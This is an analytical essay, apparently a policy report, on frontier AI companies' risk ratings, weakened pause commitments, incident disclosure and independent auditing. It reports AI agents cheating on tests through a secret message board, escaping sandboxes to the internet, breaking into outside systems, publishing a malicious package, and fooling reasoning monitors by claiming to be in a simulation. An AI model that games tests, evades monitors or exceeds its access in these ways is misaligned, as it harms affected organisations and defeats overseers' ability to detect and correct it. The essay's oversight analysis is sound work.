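Anthropic's risk rating has changed in small steps. In February the company put the risk at "very low". In April, in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, it called the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models" and said it would need to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low. In June Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of a later model's safety document from "low" to "very low" to match the main text. In August it raised the rating to "low".

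Anthropic attributed its higher risk rating to recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the company as saying its evidence would "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". So Anthropic raised the rating because it trusted its own reasoning less, which seems sensible after a summer in which several developers' agents surprised them.

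Mowshowitz would have chosen "medium". He objects that all eight routes involve fairly deliberate sabotage, whereas OpenAI's agents did most of their damage in July while trying to get a better test score. He adds that Anthropic missed its own models' break-ins during testing until the OpenAI incident prompted it to search its records, which makes it harder to believe that its monitors would notice something subtler. He also finds it odd that the report doesn't list cyberattacks among its main threats when cyber incidents caused the change in rating. These objections are strong against the claim that eight routes are enough but weaker against the report's conclusion, and he agrees that a near-term catastrophe is unlikely.

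A bigger problem is that Anthropic does not define "low" or "very low" with numbers. Its policy requires each risk report to explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. If "low" means a 0.1% chance of a disaster that kills 100 million people, the expected loss is 100,000 lives. If it means 1%, the expected loss is a million. Readers cannot tell whether Anthropic means either of these, so they cannot check how it weighs the risks against the benefits.

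Anthropic is more exact about automated research. It tested whether models could find the causes of problems that its own staff had already solved, leaving out those that Mythos Preview solves reliably. Model 2 succeeded on 62.8%, up from 54.8% for Mythos Preview, and Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its researchers would score about 85%. Outsiders can follow this score, but Anthropic wrote and marked the test itself, and its older tests have become too easy to be informative. It still rates this risk as low, though with less confidence than before, according to the security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR had already found in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion on this threat.

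The most damaging disclosure was that Anthropic's bioweapon filters did not run on its contractors' conversations with its models from May 2025 to April 2026, about 133 million exchanges, as reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company had not noticed the gap when it wrote its February report, so nobody could have found the mistake by reading it. In August, the company changed its February rating for known chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low".

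## Whether companies keep promises and report failures

Anthropic had a detailed policy on bioweapon filters but still left them off its contractors' conversations for almost a year, so a company's plans are weak evidence of how it will behave. Outsiders can learn more by comparing its past promises with its later behaviour, and by seeing what it does after something goes wrong.

### The White House commitments

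In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 companies that eventually signed the White House's 2023 commitments. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. A company earned a point only if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised. Two researchers separately scored every company on every question. They agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their co-authors.

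The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored 13%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that joined that September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments better suited the first group's existing practices. If so, the commitments may have changed those companies' behaviour less than their scores suggest.

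Companies did best on helping people recognise AI-generated audio and images, with an average score of 92%. Companies that make no audio or images got the points automatically, which raised the average. The eight that do make them averaged 84%.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia. The average is 17% in the paper's summary and 22.9% in its results, but only the lower figure fits the individual scores described there. The companies also did badly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, averaging 34%.

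Companies seem to have kept the promises that helped them sell their products. All 16 described what their models could do, which also serves as advertising. But only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared private information with the government, and no company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology. Even OpenAI got no credit for reporting its models' limitations.

A score of zero doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. The company may guard its model weights well but say little about how, to avoid helping thieves. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything.

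A company can also score well despite bad conduct. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for testing their models against every danger on the White House's list, which included cyberattacks. Three years after OpenAI promised to run such tests, its agents broke into Hugging Face during a cyberattack test. The study did not measure whether the company could run these tests safely.

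### The promise to pause

The most important promise was to stop if a model became too dangerous. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all put some form of it in their first safety frameworks and made a similar promise to governments at the Seoul summit. All four have since rewritten their frameworks.

| | Earlier promise | Later promise |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | 2023: "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if safety procedures fall behind | 2026: delay if it has a clear lead, and otherwise "strongly consider" pausing |
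| **OpenAI** | 2023: only a model whose remaining risk is "high" or lower "can be developed further" | 2025: at the "critical" level, "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards |
| **Google DeepMind** | 2024: "we would put on hold further deployment or development", or add other protocols | 2025: its response "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold" |

Anthropic's change is the largest. Its October 2024 policy still required it to pause training if a model became too capable for the security measures in place, but since February 2026 its firm promise has applied only when it is clearly ahead of competitors. Google DeepMind mostly replaced "would" with "may", and its original wording already let it run more precise tests instead of stopping.

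OpenAI's change is harder to judge. Under the 2023 rule, safeguards had to bring the remaining risk down before development could continue. OpenAI still says a critical model needs safeguards during development, but it now promises to halt development only until it has specified them. It also added its clause on competitors, which lets it lower its requirements.

Meta's 2025 framework had the bluntest instruction, which was to "stop development" if a model would uniquely enable a catastrophe and Meta could not reduce the risk. Meta replaced that framework in April 2026. Three months later, according to Axios, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded that all four companies had weakened or eliminated their commitments to pause. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts" and said it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

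The companies' main defence is that stopping alone would achieve little. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time in February that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" while competitors were racing ahead. Google DeepMind wrote in 2025 that its measures "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols".

Kaplan may be right that a lone pause would do little good, but Anthropic already had powerful rivals when it made the promise in 2023. Pausing was easy to promise then because its models were far from the danger levels. By February 2026, the company was finding it hard to show that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached one of those levels. Anthropic can fairly reply that it had expected governments and other companies to do more, and that withdrawing a promise openly is better than breaking it quietly. This is a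 good defence of the company's honesty, but it does not make its next promise any more reliable.

Suppose a company has promised to pause, a year's pause would cost it $10 billion, and the bad publicity from rewriting its policy would cost $200 million. If the company can rewrite the policy whenever it likes, the promise adds at most $200 million to its incentive to pause. Requiring a year's notice before the company could weaken the policy would add much more, because it could not drop the promise just when it was due to pause.

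### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic has since slowed down, though it had not firmly promised to. On November 30 Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, when a model learns from an enormous amount of data. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic mainly wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and would wait longer if needed. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

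StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, and one reader asked whether anyone could distinguish it from "safety-washing". The reader suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and already planned to spend those weeks refining them. Another reader answered that an employee would probably expose a sham delay.

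The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doubts that even a genuine delay will matter much. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the group's median estimate that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of six weeks, though it says the estimate is probably slightly too low. The estimated effect is small because Anthropic's researchers are still working. If they find better methods in December, a training run that starts in January can use them and recover much of the lost time.

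The forecasters think Anthropic's other new measure would do more. The company will experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to make future models more capable. If Anthropic did this throughout the period of fastest progress, Lifland expects it would delay fully automated AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The AI Futures Project wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, so it is likely to find short delays unimpressive. Its figures also come from a forecasting model with very wide uncertainty.

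More importantly, the estimate of two to three days measures how much later dangerous capabilities will arrive, which was not Anthropic's main goal. The six-week delay could be very valuable if its engineers use the time to fix a weakness that would have let a thief copy the model, even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same date. The best test is therefore what Anthropic has improved by January, and whether anyone outside the company can confirm it.

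The delay is still decent evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up an advantage for safety. Lying about it would be risky, because the company sold shares to the public on November 19 and investors could sue over a false statement. OpenAI has also said it paused training its most capable models this autumn. Both companies had by then loosened their written promises to stop, so those documents are a poor guide to whether they will stop.

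But nobody can hold a company to repeating a sacrifice unless it has promised to. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. An outsider could hardly show that Anthropic had broken this promise, because the promise depends on what the company believes.

### What OpenAI reported

It is easier to check whether companies report their failures. California's lawsuit contains the clearest allegation that a developer held something back. According to Xinhua, OpenAI allegedly acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had made only 27 public. The California Attorney General also alleges that OpenAI refused to give investigators detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. In one incident, according to the complaint, a swarm of agents gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems.

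OpenAI replied that it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem. It says it has published reports, strengthened its safeguards, notified the affected organisations and created a framework for finding and disclosing further misalignment (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

None of this explains the difference between 80 and 27, though there may be an innocent explanation. Some of the unpublished incidents may have stayed inside OpenAI's own network, or the company may have discovered them after its last report. The two counts may also use different definitions of a loss of control. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing each incident's date and severity, and whether it affected anyone else. It could do this without explaining how to repeat an attack.

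OpenAI also missed much of what its agents did. In early August it revealed at a computer security conference in Las Vegas that a group of models had set up a secret message board and used it throughout May and June to share ideas for cheating on tests. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that staff noticed the agents' first escape to the internet and cleaned up the compromised system, but did not notice when the agents broke out again two days later.

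Outsiders found some of the traces that agents left online. Fortune (2026) described agents making close to 30 edits to a chemistry wiki that a high school teacher had built. The agents left links there to help each other with tasks. Independent researchers also found more than 100 messages from agents on simple text-sharing sites. Some of these agents were working together on a question about cancer statistics in Iowa. The edits and messages did little harm, but a developer with good logs should be able to find them before outsiders do.

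A coalition of 15 states had to ask OpenAI what else it knew. In a letter of August 4, they demanded more transparency and asked for all material on earlier intrusions by OpenAI's models and on notes that a model had apparently left for future versions of itself (Pennsylvania Attorney General, 2026).

OpenAI seems willing to report some failures but not others. It volunteered embarrassing details about the message board and let outsiders publish their own account of the July attack. But if California is right, OpenAI left about two-thirds of its known incidents out of its public reports. Its ability to report failures looks worse, since it could not have told anyone about the second breakout while it was happening.

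### What Anthropic missed

Anthropic looked for similar incidents only after OpenAI announced its own, PBS reported. It used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which its model Claude might have reached the internet, and disclosed three incidents on July 30. In August, while preparing files for METR, it found a set of transcripts that the search had missed. They contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it failed to abort its task. Anthropic disclosed this incident on September 9, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

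All four incidents happened in tests that the same outside partner had built and that should not have been connected to the internet. Anthropic considers the behaviour of the model Claude Mythos 5 the most worrying. The model published a malicious package in the main public repository of Python software, and 15 systems installed it. One of those systems leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database.

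After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but four incidents are too few to test the search properly. A search that missed half of all such incidents would still find all four one time in 16.

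Claude may also miss some of its own mistakes. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation, and the monitors treated this as true.

Anthropic's own staff had made a similar mistake. In July the company described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude seemed to think its targets were part of the exercise. By September it had concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased, and that Mythos 5 in particular had ignored strong evidence that the internet was real. It admitted that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed, and said it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. Disclosing them quickly was probably right, since people whose systems have been attacked need to know soon, but it means readers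 should treat a company's first explanation as provisional.

On August 4 Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access in that test. If Anthropic alone had held the records, the public might have waited longer to hear about it.

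Anthropic seems to have been more willing than OpenAI to report failures. It published the worst transcript, corrected its explanation and disclosed the fourth incident without a subpoena. Its weakness was detecting them. Nobody at the company knew about the January incident for about seven months, and they might have taken longer to find it if METR had not needed the files.

Ranking the two companies by how many incidents they have published would be a mistake, because that number depends on how many incidents each company had, what share of them it detected, and what share of those it published. Suppose two companies each have 100 incidents. One detects 80 and publishes 40, while the other detects 10 and publishes all 10. The public learns of four times as many incidents at the first company, even though the second published everything it detected.

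California's figures imply that *w* is about a third for OpenAI. Nobody outside the two companies knows *N* or *d*, and the companies may not know them either. Penalties for concealment can raise *w*, but liability can lower *d*, as Ramakrishnan warned. A law that also required developers to keep good logs and search them regularly would help with both.

### What employees can reveal

Outsiders cannot always tell when a company has broken a promise. In July 2023 OpenAI said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control superintelligence. Ten months later, people familiar with the team told Fortune that it had never received anything like that share. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned that month and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI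 dissolved the team. Wang and her co-authors could not have found the shortage in the company's own publications.

Leike could have lost a great deal by speaking. OpenAI's exit agreements at the time barred former employees for life from criticising the company, and anyone who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who later founded the AI Futures Project, refused to sign even though the shares made up most of his family's wealth. When Vox revealed the terms in May 2024, OpenAI dropped them, released former employees from them and said it had never taken back anyone's shares. The threat alone may have been enough to keep people quiet. Anthropic had put similar terms in some severance agreements before dropping them that July.

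California's SB 53 now gives some employees of frontier developers stronger protection. A developer cannot punish them for telling the attorney general, federal authorities or certain managers about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law, and it cannot use a contract to stop them. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the person who made the report every month, and inform directors at least every quarter.

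SB 53's main weakness is that it protects only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A contractor who noticed that Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off would probably not have qualified. Neither would an ordinary engineer who saw OpenAI's agents using a secret message board, though California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected crime or breach of regulations. SB 53 also doesn't protect people who go to a journalist, such as those who described the shortage of computing power.

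The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with supporters from both parties, would go further. It would protect employees and contractors who report that a company has failed to respond to a substantial and specific danger, even if the company has broken no law. Companies could not make them sign these rights away. The bill lapses in January unless Congress passes it first.

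Stronger protection for insiders matters because their public warnings are often too vague to check. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a letter saying that "the world is in peril" and that he had seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. He did not describe a specific rule violation or incident. The California Attorney General quotes current and former OpenAI employees who fear "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". They know more about the company's models than almost anyone else, so their fear deserves attention. But a regulator could use specific evidence more easily, such as the date a model escaped or a message in which a manager dismissed a warning.

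Neither employees who leave nor those who stay are a neutral sample. The most worried are more likely to leave, and those who stay often own shares that would lose value in a scandal. This is another reason to prefer specific facts, which an investigator can check regardless of the source's motives.

Anthropic's sale of shares gives its employees another way to report problems. Federal law protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders, which might cover someone who reported that the six-week delay was a sham. For the four hacking incidents, Anthropic has also let its employees share confidential information with METR, under an agreement that initially lasts eight weeks. Anthropic says METR can also see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. An engineer who remembers something odd from last winter can therefore tell METR about it without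 first deciding whether it was illegal.

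## Whether outside auditors can check the companies

Anthropic's late discovery of its fourth hacking incident, which it describes in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), suggests that a company can learn about itself just by preparing its records for an outsider. But the main argument for auditors is that they can see confidential information the public can't, and then vouch for the company or contradict it.

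### What an outsider with access can add

Developers have some good reasons for secrecy. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some of the information behind its safety work could help malicious actors, and that some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. An evaluator who agrees to keep this information confidential can read it and publish a judgement.

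The public version of Anthropic's August risk report said AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR also read the private version, which expressed less certainty. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

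The public sentence was not false. But Anthropic's own threshold for automated research includes a doubling of the pace of progress, and anyone who read only the public version would have thought the company was more clearly below that threshold than its staff thought.

An auditor can also help a careful company. Careful and careless developers both say they are careful, so outsiders learn little from the claim unless somebody checks it. Suppose half of all developers are careful, and an auditor passes 95% of the careful ones and 20% of the careless ones. A developer that passes then has an 83% chance of being careful. If the auditor instead passes 80% of the careless ones, that chance is only 54%, compared with 50% before the audit. A careful developer should therefore prefer the strict auditor, and a careless one the lenient auditor.

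### Testing, reviewing and auditing

People use the word "audit" for several kinds of work that answer different questions and need different access.

| Work | What it can establish | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| **Testing a model** | Whether the model can or will do something dangerous | The model, preferably without its safety filters and with its reasoning visible, and enough time |
| **Reviewing a written argument** | Whether the evidence supports the company's conclusion | The full text, the data behind it and answers from staff |
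| **Auditing conduct** | Whether the company does what it says | Logs, internal systems and staff, with the auditor choosing what to examine |

Tests by outsiders can be limited. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, it gave METR ten business days of access to the model, with its reasoning visible. METR ran a small number of tests, including one of open-ended research and one based on a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. But METR (2026) based its assessment mainly on what Anthropic told it: the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR, which was not paid for the work, called the assessment preliminary and disclosed that Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

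Even a long test of a finished model would miss a lot. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so a check just before release could not have caught it. Apollo, which tests models for deception, adds that many risks depend on the procedures around a model, such as how a company responds to worrying behaviour. Apollo is trying to become an embedded evaluator, so it would benefit if companies accepted its argument.

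Anthropic's missing bioweapon filters still support Apollo's argument, because finding the gap required looking at contractors' conversations. Testing the public product or reviewing the February risk report would not have revealed it.

A fairly small audit could have found the gap. If contractors accounted for 1% of all conversations and an auditor checked 500 at random to see whether the filters had run, the chance of missing every contractor conversation would be 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. But the auditor would have to draw the sample from every conversation. If Anthropic had supplied a list of the conversations it believed were filtered, it might have left out the contractor conversations, since it did not know about the gap.

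An audit in the strict sense also needs a standard to check against, and none exists for the gravest dangers. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, calls talk of "verifying" and "auditing" premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she argues that companies' claims about loss of control are too vague to verify or disprove, and that there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to seize control. She would rather have outsiders investigate like scientists, forming hypotheses about the risk and publishing as much of the evidence as they can. Other scientists would still have to trust the evaluators' honesty, but not their judgement on difficult questions.

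Cotra is probably right about loss of control. Her objection is weaker for companies' more ordinary conduct, because a company can say precisely which conversations its filters cover, how long it keeps its logs and who can copy its weights. Auditors could check these claims now, before there is a science of misalignment.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, but its work on Anthropic's risk reports best shows what an outside reviewer can do. For the first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions. In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed a report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, again with access to an unredacted text. In the 2025 review, METR had to assume that Anthropic was answering many of its questions in good faith,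 and warned that its methods would not work against a company that tried to deceive it.

In May METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research. Anthropic gave METR additional non-public material, and METR also used some private information from its earlier review. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but did not think Anthropic had shown this.

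Anthropic surveyed its staff about how they used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor, and that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. If 15 employees all said that a model could not replace them, that would still not rule out, with 95% confidence, that nearly a fifth of the whole staff would disagree. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", which matters more in a small sample.

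METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated research in an important field. A reviewer who only had to say yes or no would have said yes, and readers would not have learned how weak Anthropic's argument was. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version of the report after these criticisms, so the review probably improved it.

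In May, METR also said that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly accelerate research before it could automate all of it, a criticism that now looks important.

METR's October review covered misalignment in high-stakes settings, the subject of the most formal argument in Anthropic's August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, called their work relatively lightweight because they relied solely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it redacted nothing. The reviewers say they made small changes in response to its comments but did not change their conclusions.

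They thought the risk was probably low, as Anthropic said, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of alignment training and safeguards. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

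This agreement is less reassuring than it sounds. If models are safe because they cannot do much harm, they become less safe as the company makes them more capable.

A veto also creates a problem even when a company doesn't use it, because readers can't tell whether any reviews were blocked. Suppose reviewers write 70 favourable reviews and 30 critical ones, and companies block half of the critical ones. The public would see 85 reviews, about 18% of them critical instead of 30%, and wouldn't know about the other 15. Anthropic deserves some credit for letting harsh reviews appear, but readers don't know whether it blocked others.

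### What Anthropic removed in November

The next assessment gave METR much more access. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They conducted about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, but that Anthropic supplied free tokens, the units in which developers measure and sell use of their models.

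METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), METR reported that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still share its broadest conclusions freely, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

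Without the redacted material, readers have to rely largely on Anthropic's version of a public index that combines many benchmarks. Progress on this index since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when it varied its methods, and it got 1.4 when it included models from every developer. An outsider could use these figures to argue either that Anthropic's pace of progress had more than doubled or that it was far from doubling.

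METR published a second document on the same day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), based on the same access and subject to similar rights to redact. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought these models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Cotra went further, writing that the company seemed to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

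The disagreement matters in practice because Anthropic's policy never requires an outside review of a model below the automated-research threshold. Anthropic decides whether a model is over the threshold, so it has a large say in whether it must accept a reviewer. It invited METR voluntarily, but a less willing company could use the same rule to keep reviewers out.

Anthropic had a better reason for the redactions than ordinary commercial secrecy. If a method makes AI research twice as fast, publishing it would help every rival do the same, which could worsen the danger METR was studying. But other scientists cannot check METR's interpretation of evidence they cannot see. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so its interpretation is the kind of judgement that Cotra did not want readers to have to trust.

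Other people could see the evidence without Anthropic publishing it. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the report, but suggests that Congress subpoena the full version. A government testing body or a second group of evaluators could also read the full version under the same duty of confidentiality as METR and say whether they agreed with METR. A conclusion reached by two independent teams would be considerably more convincing than one reached by a single team.

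### Evaluators inside the company

In September Dario Amodei promised to give outside evaluators lasting, "employee-like" access to Anthropic, and called on other frontier companies to do the same. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trained them. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

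Anthropic announced the first arrangement on October 15. Six METR employees now have Anthropic equipment, a workspace in its offices and access to its internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require them to redact certain sensitive information, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has begun discussions with Hugging Face.

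Removing the veto is a gain for the evaluators. Working inside the company should also help them notice things that nobody thought to put in a risk report. But every organisation that holds a developer's secrets gives thieves another target. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key it used for public AI models and spent a substantial amount of its credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive in either case, but it treated both as near-misses and spent more on security. Evaluators who work on Anthropic's equipment may need to take fewer secrets away with them.

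The newsletter writer SE Gyges thinks the arrangement is close to worthless. Gyges (2026) answers "No" to the question in the essay's title, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* The essay appeared a month before Anthropic announced the terms, but most of its objections still apply.

Gyges considers personal ties the most serious problem. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with close personal ties to the people under audit would normally have to withdraw. These ties do not seem to have stopped METR from criticising Anthropic, since it called one argument inadequate and publicly revealed how much evidence the company had removed. Friendship could still lead evaluators not to ask some questions, and a published review would not show this. METR would do well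 to accept Gyges's suggestion that an accounting firm review it publicly for conflicts of interest.

The objection about staffing is partly right. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. If six evaluators each read 50 transcripts a day, they would need more than 4,000 years to read the 481 million that Anthropic searched after its fourth incident. Financial auditors don't read every invoice either, and a random sample can reveal a common problem. Rare incidents are harder to find that way, so evaluators will need AI to do most of the reading. If they use Claude, it may miss the same things it missed in Anthropic's search.

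Gyges also doubts that METR is financially independent. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free tokens, which the companies normally sell. Gyges's other complaint concerns Coefficient Giving, a large funder of non-profit work on AI whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient Giving had funded a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, and the programme gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving expected the money to reach METR, but admits there is no proof.

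Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. That is a sensible minimum, but it would not exclude an evaluator whose donors do. The free tokens seem less worrying, because METR mostly used the November ones to analyse Anthropic's own data, and testing a model requires using it. The simplest remedy would be for METR to publish how many tokens it receives and how it uses them.

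The company's power to revoke access may matter most, though Gyges lists it last. A bank cannot dismiss its supervisor, but Anthropic could end METR's access or quietly narrow it. Doing so would bring bad publicity, perhaps more now that Anthropic has public shareholders. METR still has to consider the risk of losing access whenever it writes something harsh, because that would end the work it cares about. Anthropic could help without waiting for a law by signing a contract that guarantees access for two years and committing to explain publicly why any evaluator leaves.

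### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on how to keep auditors honest comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which required many industrial plants to have private auditors measure their pollution. The plants chose and paid the auditors, who reported to the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) reports a two-year randomised trial that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the regulator across 473 plants.

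The researchers randomly selected about half of the plants for a new system. These plants could no longer choose their auditor. Instead, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. Other engineers then repeated some of the measurements to check whether the auditors had reported truthfully. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

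The old system was largely corrupt. Its auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (fine particles of soot and dust), but independent measurements found that 59% did. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Even if every plant that failed its audit was over the limit, more than half of those that passed (at least 52 of every 93) were too.

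Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report a reading as legal when it wasn't. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average. That is modest compared with the differences between plants, but the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

Gujarat's auditors had the equipment to measure pollution correctly but reported false readings because they could lose customers by reporting honest ones. Technical skill will not protect AI audits from the same pressure if developers choose and pay their auditors. METR takes no fee, but Anthropic chose it and controls its access, so ending payment removes only part of the problem.

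Other parts of the comparison are weaker. A second engineer can repeat a measurement at the same chimney, but two competent teams could honestly disagree about whether a model is misaligned. Random assignment was also easy in Gujarat because it had hundreds of plants and many auditors, whereas there are only a handful of frontier developers and perhaps not many more organisations that could examine one well. The trial also combined random assignment, central payment, repeat measurements and an accuracy bonus, so it cannot show how much each contributed to the improvement.

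Repeat checks would probably be the easiest part to copy. A government institute could redo a random fifth of an auditor's tests and recount a sample of its logs. Suppose a lenient report brings an auditor $200,000 in future business, and an auditor caught writing one loses a licence worth $2 million. If repeat checks catch one lenient report in five, a lenient report costs the auditor $400,000 on average, twice what it brings in. This assumes the institute can tell leniency from an honest mistake, which is more realistic for missing logs than for a judgement about a model's aims.

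### Compulsory audits and licensed verifiers

Some laws are moving towards compulsory checks. Illinois will require yearly audits of large frontier developers from 2028. The EU's Code of Practice asks companies that sign it to have independent evaluators test models with systemic risk. The Code excuses them if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they look for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one. The second exception may be necessary while evaluators are scarce, but it lets developers benefit from the shortage.

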